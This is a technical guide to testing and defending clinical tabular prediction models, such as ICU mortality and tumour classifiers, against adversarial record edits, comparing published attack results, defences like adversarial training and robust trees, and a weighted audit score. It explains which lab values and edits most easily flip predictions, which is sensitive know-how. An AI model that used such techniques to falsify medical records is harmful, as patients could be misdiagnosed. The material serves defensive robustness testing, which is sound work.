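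The genetic search made little difference for STG, RLN and VIME, but it lowered TabPFN v2's recall from 49.2% to 30.8%. This fits Scholten's finding that TabPFN's gradients are a poor guide to its errors. Djilani and colleagues also found that a longer search further lowered the recall of both TabPFN v2 and TabICL, so 30.8% probably overstates TabPFN v2's recall under attack.

Weaker attacks made the networks look much more robust. In the original CAA experiments, LowProFool did not change the recall of any network on the WiDS data. Kireev and colleagues' search through feasible records took almost three hours on TabNet and left its recall at 73.1%, while CAA took 25 seconds and left it at 5.3%. Without its schedule for shortening the steps, CAPGD left TabNet's recall at 42.3% instead of 10.2%.

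Models also looked safer when attacks ignored the rules about features. Such an attack by Simonetto and colleagues reduced TabNet's recall only to 73.1%, probably because most of the altered records were invalid and counted as failed attacks. A hospital that rejects inconsistent records might therefore stop attacks that ignore the rules but not attacks that follow them.

Simonetto and colleagues also varied the budget:

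| Recall under CAA | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 70.3% | 63.8% | 50.2% | 7.8% |
| RLN | 69.8% | 60.9% | 41.5% | 2.2% |
| VIME | 61.4% | 50.3% | 27.8% | 8.4% |
| TabTransformer | 61.9% | 45.9% | 22.6% | 2.6% |
| TabNet | 29.4% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 5.2% |

TabNet's recall rises between ε = 1 and ε = 5, which must be a failure of the attack's search. Simonetto and colleagues warn that inconsistencies between the rules can produce invalid records at large perturbation budgets.

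### Attacks through another model

Testing XGBoost only through a surrogate would have made it look much more robust than it is. Djilani and colleagues built altered records to fool each of the other eight models, then tested XGBoost on them. Its recall was 70.7% on the records built against RLN and 56.7% on those built against TabICL, the most effective surrogate, compared with 35.7% under direct attack. For the random forest, one surrogate, TabNet, was almost as effective as a direct attack, reducing recall to 11.9% compared with 11.0%.

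An attacker doesn't need the hospital's exact context to copy a foundation model. Djilani and colleagues built attacks on copies of TabPFN v2 whose context was either a tenth of the target's or a new sample of 10,000 patients from the same training data. These attacks lowered the target's recall to 36.9% and 35.4%, respectively, close to the 30.8% that an attacker with the exact context achieved. TabICL was harder to attack this way. Its recall fell to 50.4% and 40.3%, compared with 30.5% when the attacker had the exact context.

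### When a defended model flags everyone

*TabularBench* repeats the WiDS test on networks that Simonetto and colleagues trained on attacked records, a defence called adversarial training. Recall alone can make this defence look much better or worse than it is, because a model can raise its recall by predicting death more often. The last two columns below help detect this. The share of patients flagged is calculated from each model's recall, its precision (the share of its death predictions that were correct) and the 9% death rate. Each cell gives the value for ordinary training, then adversarial training.

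| Model | Recall, original records | Recall under CAA | All patients flagged | AUROC, original records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 75.5% → 77.3% | 45.9% → 65.1% | 24% → 26% | 0.874 → 0.869 |
| RLN | 77.5% → 78.0% | 60.9% → 66.6% | 25% → 26% | 0.869 → 0.867 |
| VIME | 72.3% → 72.1% | 50.3% → 52.1% | 22% → 22% | 0.865 → 0.858 |
| STG | 77.6% → 62.6% | 63.8% → 45.2% | 27% → 15% | 0.866 → 0.865 |
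| TabNet | 79.7% → 98.4% | 5.3% → 58.4% | 28% → 98% | 0.870 → 0.835 |

After adversarial training, TabNet predicts death for 98% of patients and its overall accuracy is 10.4%, so its apparent gain, the largest of any model, is hard to trust. It still ranks patients fairly well, so a higher threshold would make it usable again but would also lower its recall under attack. STG's AUROC hardly changed, but it flags far fewer patients after adversarial training, so it misses more deaths with or without an attack. The gains for TabTransformer and RLN are more believable because these models flag about as many patients as before.

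For STG, the detailed results in *TabularBench* are more reliable than the summary table. The table lists recall under attack for the version without adversarial training as 50.3%, which is the figure for VIME. The detailed results give 63.8%, which matches the original CAA study. *TabularBench* also states that adversarial training improves robustness in every case, but this is false for STG with either figure.

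Simonetto and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture of real and artificial patients. At least eight of the resulting WiDS models predict death for everyone, so their recall is 100% both before and after the attack. An RLN model that combined adversarial training with artificial patients from a generator called TVAE was more useful. Its recall fell from 77.5% to 71.1% under attack, and it flagged about 29% of patients.

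Djilani and colleagues tried a different defence for the foundation models, which changes the context and leaves the model's weights alone. They split the context into five parts, attacked each part using the others as context, and replaced the original records with the attacked ones while keeping the true labels. They repeated this for up to 20 rounds with a budget of 0.3, then tested the result at the usual 0.5:

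| Version | TabPFN v2, original records | TabPFN v2, under CAA | TabICL, original records | TabICL, under CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.7% | 30.8% | 75.5% | 30.5% |
| Context attacked with CAA | 70.7% | 51.5% | 76.2% | 54.7% |
| Context attacked with CAPGD only | 70.7% | 42.5% | 75.5% | 50.3% |
| Weights retrained with CAA | 73.3% | 31.1% | 71.6% | 32.2% |

With the CAA context, TabPFN v2 still flagged about 18% of patients and TabICL flagged 23%, up from 21%, so the improvement didn't come from flagging everyone. The CAPGD row is also encouraging because that defence never used the genetic search included in the test. However, RLN and TabTransformer with ordinary adversarial training still predicted more of the deaths under attack, about 65% to 67%.

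### Records that change over time

The WiDS models use one row per patient, but many hospital models use hourly data. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked one such model in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*. They used 37,559 records from MIMIC-III, an older collection from the same hospital as MIMIC-IV. Each record had six vital signs and 13 laboratory results for each of 48 hours, and 11.1% of the patients died. The model, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), processed the hours in order and carried information forward. It had an AUROC of 0.909 and predicted 81% of deaths.

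Sun and colleagues wanted to find the few entries that matter most, so their attack penalizes the total size of the edits. For an original record $X$, it looks for an altered record $\tilde X$ that minimizes

$$\max\bigl\{z_{\text{original}}(\tilde X) - z_{\text{other}}(\tilde X),\ 0\bigr\} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}|\tilde X_{ij} - X_{ij}|$$

where the two $z$ terms are the network's scores for the original prediction and the opposite one. The first part reaches zero when the prediction is about to change. After each gradient step, the attack resets very small edits to zero, so most of the record stays the same. A larger λ leaves fewer edits, but they have to be bigger.

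The attack changed the model's prediction from survival to death for more than half of the correctly classified survivors by altering about 3% of the record, or roughly 27 of 912 entries. Each edit was less than 15% of the measurement's range. Changing a correct prediction of death to survival was harder.

For a measurement with a bell-shaped distribution, an edit of 0.15 on Sun and colleagues' scaled data can be as large as 0.8 standard deviations, which is 16 times the limit in Eniolade's ICU audit. Before scaling, Sun and colleagues replaced values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the data. The remaining range is at most four interquartile ranges wide, and the edit is 0.15 of that range. This replacement also removed extreme values, which often belong to the sickest patients.

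To rank the measurements, Sun and colleagues took the largest edit in any patient at each hour, multiplied it by the share of patients whose value the attack changed, and added the results over all 48 hours. The top five in each direction were:

| Rank | Survival changed to death | Score | Death changed to survival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium | 0.64 | Creatinine | 1.95 |
| 2 | Arterial carbon dioxide | 0.61 | Sodium | 1.48 |
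| 3 | Bicarbonate | 0.57 | Lactate | 0.72 |
| 4 | Glucose | 0.51 | Bicarbonate | 0.56 |
| 5 | Creatinine | 0.46 | pH | 0.54 |

Laboratory results filled the first six places in the lists for both directions, with albumin sixth in each. Temperature was last or next to last. Testing a model that uses only vital signs therefore can't show how vulnerable a model with laboratory results would be. The exact order is less certain, because a single patient with an unusually large edit can raise a measurement's score.

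The attack mostly changed values from recent hours. For false predictions of death, the most sensitive entries were carbon dioxide, albumin and glucose in the final hour, although respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and sodium tended to matter more in earlier hours. In two example patients, timing reversed the effect of raising sodium, which pushed the prediction toward survival between hours 38 and 44 but toward death at hour 48.

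Sun and colleagues suggest that clinicians use these results to decide which measurements need extra care and how often to repeat laboratory tests. This is reasonable, but a high score may mean only that a measurement is important, since a good mortality model should react to measurements such as lactate.

A person also couldn't make some of the hourly edits. Sun and colleagues filled missing values with the patient's average, and hospitals don't usually repeat laboratory tests every hour, so many of the laboratory entries are probably averages. The attack can change one of these averages without changing the measurements behind it, whereas altering a real sodium result would change the average and every hour filled with it. A more realistic test would edit the original results and then rebuild the hourly record.

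### Models that react too little

A model can also pass an attack test because its output barely changes when its inputs change. Suppose two models give a patient with a systolic pressure of 120 mmHg a 10% risk of death. Each 1 mmHg fall in pressure adds 0.05 to the log-odds of death in model A but only 0.005 in model B.

| Systolic pressure | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10% | 10% |
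| 115 (possible measurement error) | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| 80 (dangerously low) | 45% | 12% |

Model B is more robust to a 5 mmHg error, but its prediction barely changes when the patient goes into shock. The WiDS models that predict death for everyone are the extreme case, since their prediction stays the same whether a patient deteriorates or recovers.

A tester can check for this fault by making a patient's record clearly worse and seeing whether the predicted risk rises. The changes should be large and clinically consistent, such as a falling blood pressure with a rising heart rate, and a clinician should confirm that the new record describes a sicker patient. Testing several levels of severity is better than testing one, because it can reveal a predicted risk that rises and then falls. An unchanged prediction may be an error in this test because the patient's condition has changed, whereas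 in an attack the true label stays the same and the prediction should too.

The direction of each edit is also worth checking against its effect on the prediction. In one of Sun and colleagues' example patients, *lowering* creatinine helped change the prediction from survival to death. High creatinine usually indicates failing kidneys, so the model may have learned something wrong, although low creatinine can also be a sign of muscle loss. An attack result that lists only the size of each edit would not show this.

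### Comparing results across studies

The WiDS results from the three studies are comparable because they share the data, the attack, the budget and the definition of robust accuracy. The foundation models are a partial exception, since they used data from at most 10,000 patients while the other models trained on the full training set. Small differences between models also call for caution because the published margins of error, usually well under one percentage point, come from repeating the attack on the same trained models. They don't show how much the results would change with retrained models or different patients.

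Comparisons between WiDS and MIMIC results are much less useful:

| Study | Patients attacked | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three WiDS studies | Patients who died | L2 distance of 0.5 across 186 features, probably as fractions of their ranges | Recall |
| Sun and colleagues, MIMIC-III | Survivors and patients who died, separately | No fixed limit; the attack favors few, small edits | Share of predictions changed and size of edits |
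| Eniolade, MIMIC-IV | Survivors and patients who died | 0.05 standard deviations for each of eight features | AUROC drop |

Sun and colleagues' main result concerns survivors whom the model wrongly predicts will die, while every WiDS result concerns deaths that the model misses, so ranking the LSTM against XGBoost on these figures makes no sense. A small AUROC drop in the MIMIC-IV audit also doesn't suggest that a model would withstand the WiDS attack, which can make far larger changes.

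It is safer to compare how models rank within each study. Poor results on several datasets under the same attack are better evidence of a weakness in TabNet than one low score. Simonetto and colleagues found that CAA reduced TabNet's accuracy to 11.0% or less on all four datasets they tested, while STG stayed above 50% on each.

To compare a new ICU model with the WiDS results, a tester should train it on the WiDS data and run CAA with the published rules and a budget of 0.5. The tester should also set the threshold so that both models flag the same share of unaltered patients, for example 25%. Otherwise, the model that predicts death more often has an advantage before the attack begins.

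## Choosing and applying a defence

A tester who has found a clinical model to be fragile can retrain it, change how it turns scores into decisions, or screen the records it receives. The most common defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked records with their true labels. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues treat it as a min-max problem:

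$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^n \;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J(x_i+\delta,\,y_i;\,\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the edit to patient $i$'s record, within the budget, that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on these worst cases instead of the original records. FGSM approximates the inner maximum with one step and PGD with several, so training with PGD usually comes closer to solving the full min-max problem.

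Logistic regression needs no approximation. Let $m_i$ be the patient's log-odds, with the sign reversed for negative cases, so that a correct prediction has a positive $m_i$. The worst edit lowers every $m_i$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, and the training problem becomes

$$\min_{w,b}\sum_{i=1}^n \ln\bigl(1+e^{-m_i+\varepsilon\|w\|_1}\bigr)$$

The defence penalises every weight. With the other weights held fixed, a feature gets a nonzero weight only if its averages in the two classes differ by more than 2ε. Patients whom the other features classify poorly count more heavily in these averages. At ε = 0.3 standard deviations, the threshold is 0.6, so a vital sign that differs by 0.5 standard deviations between survivors and patients who died would get a weight of zero. The vital sign is informative in unchanged records, but an attacker could more than cancel the difference.

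### The training loop for a small network

For a neural network, the tester alternates between attacking and training:

1. Scale the features and set the limits on edits as for an attack.
2. Take a batch of training patients, for example 64.
3. Run PGD on the batch against the network's current weights, within those limits.
4. Combine the attacked records with the originals in a chosen proportion, and keep the true labels.
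5. Update the weights once to lower the loss on the combined batch.
6. Repeat with the next batch, and compute new attacks each time, because an edit that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.
7. After each pass through the data, check the accuracy on original and attacked validation records, and keep the version with the best balance between them.

Three choices determine how strong the defence is, and the first is ε, the limit on how far the attack can change an input. If ε is too small, the network learns little. If it is so large that the attack can make a typical survivor's record look like a typical fatal case, no model can classify both correctly, and training may produce one that predicts the same class for everyone. The limit should also exclude changes that reflect a real difference in a patient's condition, or the network will learn to ignore them.

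The number of attack steps used in training matters because a network can learn to resist one-step attacks but remain vulnerable to attacks with more steps. Ten steps require ten extra gradient computations per record, so training takes about 11 times as long, which is practical for a network with eight vital signs as inputs.

The share of attacked records in the training data controls the balance between accuracy on original records and accuracy on attacked ones. Madry and colleagues describe replacing every training record with an attacked one. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses equal numbers of attacked and original records for adversarial training of trees.

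### What it costs on unchanged records

Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees on the Diabetes data and allowed the attack to change each feature by up to 5% of its range. Adversarial training raised the error rate on unchanged test records from 22.7% to 26.6%, but lowered the error rate under the worst possible edits from 55.2% to 46.8%. The percentages fit a test set of 154 patients, so the model made six more errors on unchanged records (41 instead of 35) and 13 fewer under attack (72 instead of 85).

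If missed cases and false alarms count equally, this trade reduces total errors only when more than about 32% of records (6 in 19) contain worst-case edits. No hospital is likely to face that many. The calculation would change if an attacked error did much more harm than an ordinary one, or if the attacker targeted a small group of important cases. The loss of performance on unchanged records also varies. In the *TabularBench* results, adversarial training barely lowered the AUROC of most of the WiDS networks on these records.

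In *Trustworthy AI for medical decisions*, Muhammad, Ghergherehchi and colleagues (2026) trained Parkinson's disease classifiers on data from about 1,080 people in a research cohort. One table compares a neural network with and without adversarial debiasing, which the table calls "adversarial robustness". Accuracy was 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points lower with it. Adversarial debiasing is a fairness method that trains a classifier against a second model that tries to guess a patient's race, age group or sex. It doesn't train the network on altered measurements. The study's attacks also differ from gradient-sign and boundary attacks. One flips 5% of the training labels, which is poisoning, and the other adds a column that reveals a patient's demographic group 90% of the time.

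### Why the loop does not work directly on trees

A tree has no useful gradient, so step 3 needs a surrogate or a search that uses only the model's outputs. Step 5 is a bigger problem because a boosted model keeps its existing trees and adds new ones, whereas a neural network can adjust all of its weights after every batch. If the tester attacks the boosted model after each round and adds the adversarial examples to the training data, only the later trees learn from them.

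In 2016, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph added attacked records during boosting. Their model became harder to fool by changing a few features, but easier to fool with small L1, L2 or L∞ changes. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hongge Chen (not the Chen of HopSkipJump), Zhang and colleagues think this happened because the fragile early trees were still in the model, where an attacker could exploit them.

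A random forest's trees are trained independently of one another, so the tester can attack the finished forest, add the attacked records to the training pool and grow a new forest. The new trees may have different cutoffs and weak points. Each attacked record covers only one combination of edits. If every feature can move up or down by ε, there are 512 combinations of full-size edits for nine features and more than a billion for 30. Attacked records made using a surrogate model may not change the trees' predictions at all.

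### Choosing each split for its worst case

The tester can change the rule for choosing a tree's splits instead of adding attacked records. The ordinary training algorithm tests many features and cutoffs and keeps the split that best separates the classes. Chen and colleagues' method scores each split by how well it would separate the classes after an attack.

Only patients within ε of the cutoff can change sides. Suppose a candidate split puts ten benign tumors on the left and ten malignant ones on the right, with four of the benign and three of the malignant tumors within ε of the cutoff. Without an attack, all 20 are on the correct side. Moving all seven to the right leaves 16 correct, moving all seven to the left leaves 17, and switching the side of each leaves only 13. A split on another feature misplaces two tumors but has none within ε of its cutoff. It gets 18 right whatever the attacker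 does, so it is the better choice, although an ordinary tree-building algorithm would choose the first split.

Finding the exact worst case can be slow because any combination of patients near the cutoff may move. For XGBoost, Chen and colleagues check only the four cases in the example: nobody moves, everyone near the cutoff goes left, everyone goes right, or everyone switches sides. They compare the cases using XGBoost's own score instead of the number correct. The method also accepts a separate limit for each feature, so a tester can enter the clinical limits directly. Some models trained this way needed deeper trees to keep their accuracy. Making ordinary trees shallower instead did little for robustness in tests on images of digits.

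Andriushchenko and Hein go further by considering the whole set of boosted trees whenever they add a new one. For each patient, they find the worst score that each tree could give within the budget and add these scores. Suppose three trees give a malignant tumor scores of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1, where a positive total means malignant. If their worst scores within the budget are 0.4, 0.1 and −0.3, the total is still 0.2, so no allowed edit can change the prediction. If the total were negative, an allowed edit might or might not be able to change it, because one tree's worst case might require a larger area and another's a smaller one, and no single record can have both. They choose each new tree to reduce the loss calculated from these worst-case totals.

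Andriushchenko and Hein calculate the worst case exactly for decision stumps, which are trees with one split. Each stump uses one feature, so they find the worst edit to each feature separately and add up the effects.

They compared the methods on Wisconsin breast cancer data, with every feature scaled to the range 0 to 1 and ε = 0.3. The numbers of errors assume a test set of 137 biopsies, which fits all the percentages:

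| Boosted trees | Errors on unchanged records | Errors under the worst allowed edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.7% (1) | 81.0% (111) |
| Attacked records added | 0.0% (0) | 27.0% (37) |
| Chen and colleagues' splits | 0.7% (1) | 13.1% (18) |
| Andriushchenko and Hein's method | 0.7% (1) | 6.6% (9) |

Andriushchenko and Hein computed these figures with an exact solver that determines whether any edit within the budget changes the prediction, so gradient masking cannot explain the improvement. The attacked records in the second row came from random searches on the trees, without a surrogate. Records made through a poorly matched surrogate would probably have helped less.

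Chen and colleagues used a version of the data with 683 records and ten features. This is not WDBC, and appears to be the older Wisconsin dataset with incomplete cases removed. That dataset has only nine medical features, so the tenth is probably the sample number. Andriushchenko and Hein's percentages are consistent with the same test set.

The attack budget is also hard to interpret on the older dataset. Grades are whole numbers from 1 to 10, so a budget of 0.3 of the range allows a change of 2.7, but a real grade could change by at most 2. An attack could raise a grade from 3 to 5.7 and cross a cutoff at 5.5, although the highest real grade within the budget is 5. The table may therefore overstate how many errors a realistic attacker could cause, particularly for the ordinary trees. The ranking of the methods is more convincing, because Andriushchenko and Hein's trees had the lowest error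 under attack on all eight datasets in their comparison.

On the Diabetes data, trees using Chen and colleagues' splits made 34 errors on unchanged records and 62 under attack, compared with 35 and 85 for ordinary trees. This defence therefore caused no measurable loss of accuracy on unchanged records. Andriushchenko and Hein's method made fewer errors under attack (55) but more on unchanged records (42). For a hospital that expects few attacks, Chen and colleagues' splits would be the better choice here.

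In the worst case, training time for Andriushchenko and Hein's method grows with the square of the number of training records, whereas XGBoost's grows only slightly faster than the number of records. The difference hardly matters for a few hundred biopsies, but it could be a burden with the tens of thousands of ICU records in Eniolade's audit.

Later methods let the tester specify what the attacker can change. *Treant* (2019) does this through rules written by the tester, and chooses each split to minimize the loss under attack. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), this flexibility makes *Treant* slower, while GROOT efficiently calculates the worst case when each feature has its own limit.

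### Attacking the fields behind the features

Many clinical models read values that software has calculated from other values, such as the highest heart rate in the past day. Fraud detectors also use calculated values, and *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) presents a training loop designed for them. It uses a LightGBM model (a form of gradient-boosted trees) to flag fraudulent card payments. One of the model's features might be the number of payments made with a card in the last 24 hours. Changing this count directly from 5 to 12 could create a record that no real sequence of payments would produce.

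Melo and colleagues attack the fields that a fraudster controls, such as the amount, time, location and card, and then recalculate or estimate the features that depend on them. A greedy search tries different values for every field and keeps the change that lowers the fraud score most. They replace some of the original fraud cases with attacked ones, add more trees to the model, attack again, and continue until performance stops improving. Attacking 5% of the fraud cases was enough. Larger shares brought faster improvement at first, but similar final robustness and worse performance on unchanged records.

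The training data came from about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Melo and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a false positive rate of 1%, because a bank can investigate only a small number of alerts. Adversarial training lowered this score by 4% to 7% on unchanged test records, but prevented a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Training on stronger attacks didn't always help, as a model trained on attacks that couldn't change the card resisted small attacks better than models trained on stronger ones.

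This is a useful template for an ICU model that uses hourly averages or for billing claims. However, boosting leaves the original trees in place here too, and Melo and colleagues appear to have tested the final models with the same kind of search they used in training. The loop also attacks only fraud cases, so the clinical equivalent would protect against attacks that hide a cancer but not against those that cause false alarms.

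### How a defence can learn the label

An adversarially trained model can perform well under attack by recognizing the attack instead of the disease. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, calls this label leaking, though the usual term is now label leakage. The true label determines the direction of a gradient-sign attack, so the attack's pattern can reveal the label. By their definition, leakage occurs when a model correctly classifies a record attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same record attacked without using it.

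The risk is greatest with a linear surrogate, which shifts all positive cases by one fixed vector and all negative cases by its opposite. Take Eniolade's raw budget of 0.15 on WDBC, and suppose that the surrogate gives mean smoothness a positive weight. The attack lowers smoothness for malignant tumors and raises it for benign ones:

| Records | Range of mean smoothness |
|---|---|
| Malignant, attacked | −0.097 to 0.013 |
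| All tumors, unchanged | 0.053 to 0.163 |
| Benign, attacked | 0.203 to 0.313 |

The three ranges don't overlap, so a tree needs only two splits, at 0.03 and 0.18, to identify every attacked record and its label. It can use the other features to classify unchanged records, so its accuracy on those need not suffer. The model would score 100% under this attack without learning anything new about tumors.

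It would also have a new weakness. An attacker who *adds* 0.15 to the smoothness of a malignant tumor moves it into the range that the tree has learned to classify as benign. The tester can check for this weakness by applying each class's shift to the other class. A robust model's predictions should not depend on which shift is applied.

Smaller perturbation budgets make leakage harder because attacked and unchanged values overlap. But a deep tree can still separate attacked records from unchanged ones by combining several features, and a heart rate of 87.1 in a column of whole numbers is another clue that a record was attacked. Rounding attacked values to the precision used in the chart removes that clue.

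Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect disappears when the attack doesn't use the true label, and recommended using the model's predicted label instead. This advice is less helpful for WDBC. When a model classifies 97% of biopsies correctly, its predicted label is almost always the true one, so the attack's direction still reveals the diagnosis. It is better to vary the attack by using several surrogates, changing random subsets of features, and drawing the size of each edit at random up to the limit. If the surrogate is linear, random starts alone won't solve the problem, because a well-configured PGD attack ends at the same shift from every start.

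Accuracy that is higher under attack than on unchanged records is a warning sign. Muhammad and colleagues cite an image classifier whose accuracy fell from 90.1% to 27.38% under FGSM, then rose to 96.61% after adversarial training. If the last figure refers to attacked images, the defended model was more accurate on those than the original model was on clean images, and label leakage is a likely explanation.

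### Why Platt scaling leaves AUROC unchanged

Lists of safeguards often include calibration, which adjusts a model's risks to match how often the outcome occurs. Platt scaling does this by fitting two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on held-out patients and converting each score $s$ to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

When $a$ is positive, as it is for any model with a useful ranking, a higher score always gives a higher predicted risk, so Platt scaling keeps the patients in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so Platt scaling can't change it before or after an attack. A gradient-sign attack on the calibrated model also produces the same altered records as one on the uncalibrated model, because multiplying the gradient by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

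Platt scaling can still change accuracy by moving the decision threshold. In the six-patient example from the beginning, the attack left three patients correctly classified and an AUROC of 0.56. Take $s$ to be the log-odds, and let $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.5:

| Patient | Truth | Risk after attack | Risk after attack and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | malignant | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| B | malignant | 0.45 | 0.57 |
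| C | malignant | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| D | benign | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| E | benign | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| F | benign | 0.20 | 0.29 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model now detects B and C but raises a false alarm for E, so robust accuracy rises from 50% to 67%. The AUROC is still 0.56. Applying a lower threshold of 0.38 to the original risks would have given the same predictions.

A reported change in AUROC after Platt scaling must therefore have another cause, most likely that the software also retrained the model. By default, scikit-learn's calibration tool trains several copies on different parts of the data and averages their calibrated risks, which can change how patients rank by risk.

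### Checking incoming records

A range check rejects values that are impossible or that the device couldn't have recorded. It would stop an attack that changes smoothness by the full raw WDBC budget. A consistency check compares fields with each other, and would catch a systolic pressure below the diastolic one or an average that doesn't match the readings used to calculate it. For ICU patients, software can also compare a new value with the previous hour's.

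These checks miss any edit that leaves the record believable, such as lowering a blood pressure by 5 mmHg. In the WiDS results, attacks that followed the data's rules did far more damage than those that ignored them. Strict limits can also reject records from the sickest patients, so a failed check should send the record to staff for confirmation instead of suppressing the prediction.

### Voting over noisy copies

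Randomized smoothing makes many copies of a record, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the model predicts most often. It works with trees as well as networks because it needs only their predictions. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $q$ of all possible noisy copies gets the winning class, no edit with an L2 size below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q)$ can change the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The tester can run only a finite number of copies, so $q$ has to be estimated cautiously.

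With σ = 0.25 and $q$ = 0.99, the guarantee covers an L2 distance of 0.58, measured in the features' standard deviations. It therefore holds when all six vital signs in the ICU model change by up to 0.24 each, but when all 30 WDBC features change, the limit is 0.11 each. For a borderline patient whose predicted class gets 60% of the votes, the guaranteed distance falls to 0.06.

Randomised smoothing gives no guarantee against edits larger than its certified radius. Within that radius, it guarantees only that the vote will stay the same, not that the vote is correct. Adding noise to sex or other categorical variables makes no sense, so the guarantee can't cover changes to them. Andriushchenko and Hein left smoothing out of their comparison because it was competitive only for small L∞ budgets.

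### Matching the defence to the model and attacker

| Model | Attacker | Defence to try first | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Changes fields without checking whether the record is plausible | Range and consistency checks | Believable edits |
| Logistic regression | Makes small edits to every field | Training on the exact worst-case loss | Edits beyond the training budget; weak features lose their weight |
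| Small neural network | Knows the weights and makes small edits to every field | Adversarial training with PGD over many steps | Edits beyond the training budget; some loss of accuracy on unchanged records |
| XGBoost or random forest | Makes small edits, with or without access to the trees | Worst-case splits with a limit for each feature | Edits beyond those limits; slower training |
| Boosted trees with calculated features | Changes charted values or billing fields | Adversarial training on the original fields, with recalculated features | Other search methods; weak early trees |
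| Closed model that the hospital can't retrain | Sees only the predicted class | Input checks and limits on repeated queries; randomized smoothing if the software allows many predictions per patient | Borderline patients and attacks prepared on another model |

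## A worked audit: six models with different defences

Eniolade's audit applies the same four tests to three kinds of model: a logistic regression with no defence, a random forest with Platt scaling, and XGBoost with adversarial training. Eniolade trained each kind once on WDBC and once on the eight MIMIC-IV features, then gave each of the six resulting models a Security Posture Score (SPS) from 0 to 100. The undefended logistic regression scores 56.84 on WDBC and 55.60 on MIMIC-IV, while the adversarially trained XGBoost scores 90.41 and 77.71. Much of the difference probably comes from the design of the tests and the choice of models, not the defences.

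The logistic regressions use scikit-learn's default penalty on large weights. The random forests have 100 trees with at most ten levels of splits, and Eniolade fitted the Platt scaling on a separate set of patients. For XGBoost, Eniolade ran a gradient-sign attack on the training records at each boosting round and added the altered records to the training data. XGBoost has no usable gradient, so the attack presumably used gradients from a surrogate model, as it does in the test.

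### Four tests and a weighted sum

The gradient-sign test counts for 35% of the score. It fits a logistic regression surrogate to 30% of the training data, uses the surrogate's gradients to alter 100 test records, and measures how far the audited model's AUROC falls:

$$s_{\text{fgsm}} = \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - (\text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{attacked}})\bigr)$$

The budget is 0.15 in raw units for WDBC and 0.05 standard deviations for MIMIC-IV.

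A membership inference test counts for 25% and measures privacy. The attacker tries to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data, which is often possible because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on. Eniolade trains four random forests, known as shadow models, on known subsets of the data. A classifier learns from their outputs how predictions for training records differ from predictions for other records, then guesses which patients the audited model trained on. If a share $a$ of the guesses is correct, the component is

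$$s_{\text{mi}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ 1 - 2(a - 0.5))\bigr)$$

Guessing no better than a coin toss gives the model a score of 1, and guessing perfectly gives it 0.

Calibration counts for 20%. The test sorts patients into ten bands by predicted risk and compares the average prediction in each band with the share of patients who had the outcome. The average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each band, is the expected calibration error (ECE), and

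$$s_{\text{ece}} = \max(0,\ 1 - 12 \times \text{ECE})$$

Any ECE above 1/12, or 0.083, therefore scores 0.

The last 20% comes from the straight-line boundary walk, with 50 patients and at most 100 steps of 0.05 each:

$$s_{\text{ba}} = \frac{\text{mean number of steps}}{100}$$

The SPS is the weighted sum of the four components, multiplied by 100. For the logistic regression on WDBC, it is

$$0.35(0.004) + 0.25(0.991) + 0.20(0.622) + 0.20(0.974) = 0.5684$$

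which gives 56.84. These are the reference scores for all six models:

| Data | Model | Gradient-sign | Membership | Calibration | Boundary | SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDBC | Logistic regression, no defence | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.84 |
| WDBC | Random forest, Platt scaling | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 71.21 |
| WDBC | XGBoost, adversarial training | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.41 |
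| MIMIC-IV | Logistic regression, no defence | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.60 |
| MIMIC-IV | Random forest, Platt scaling | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.416 | 59.60 |
| MIMIC-IV | XGBoost, adversarial training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 77.71 |

Models that score 80 or more are rated "production", those that score 65 to 80 are rated "conditional", and those that score lower are rated "not recommended". Only XGBoost on WDBC is rated "production".

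Eniolade derived the weights and cut-offs in a companion preprint, with input from clinical informatics practitioners, compliance specialists and researchers on adversarial attacks, and acknowledges that nobody independent has yet validated the result. Weighting all four components equally would leave every verdict the same, although the logistic regression on WDBC would score 64.8 and only just miss "conditional".

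The name SPS also refers to more than one formula. *healthsec-mcp*, a security tool from MichaelEnny, the GitHub account that also hosts the audit's code, defines an SPS with nine inputs. One is the worst AUROC drop from any attack, and the rest cover threat tests, access control, audit logs and compliance with health-data standards. Calibration and membership inference are not among the inputs. The tool's reference example scores 78.9, which is not comparable with the 77.71 in the table above.

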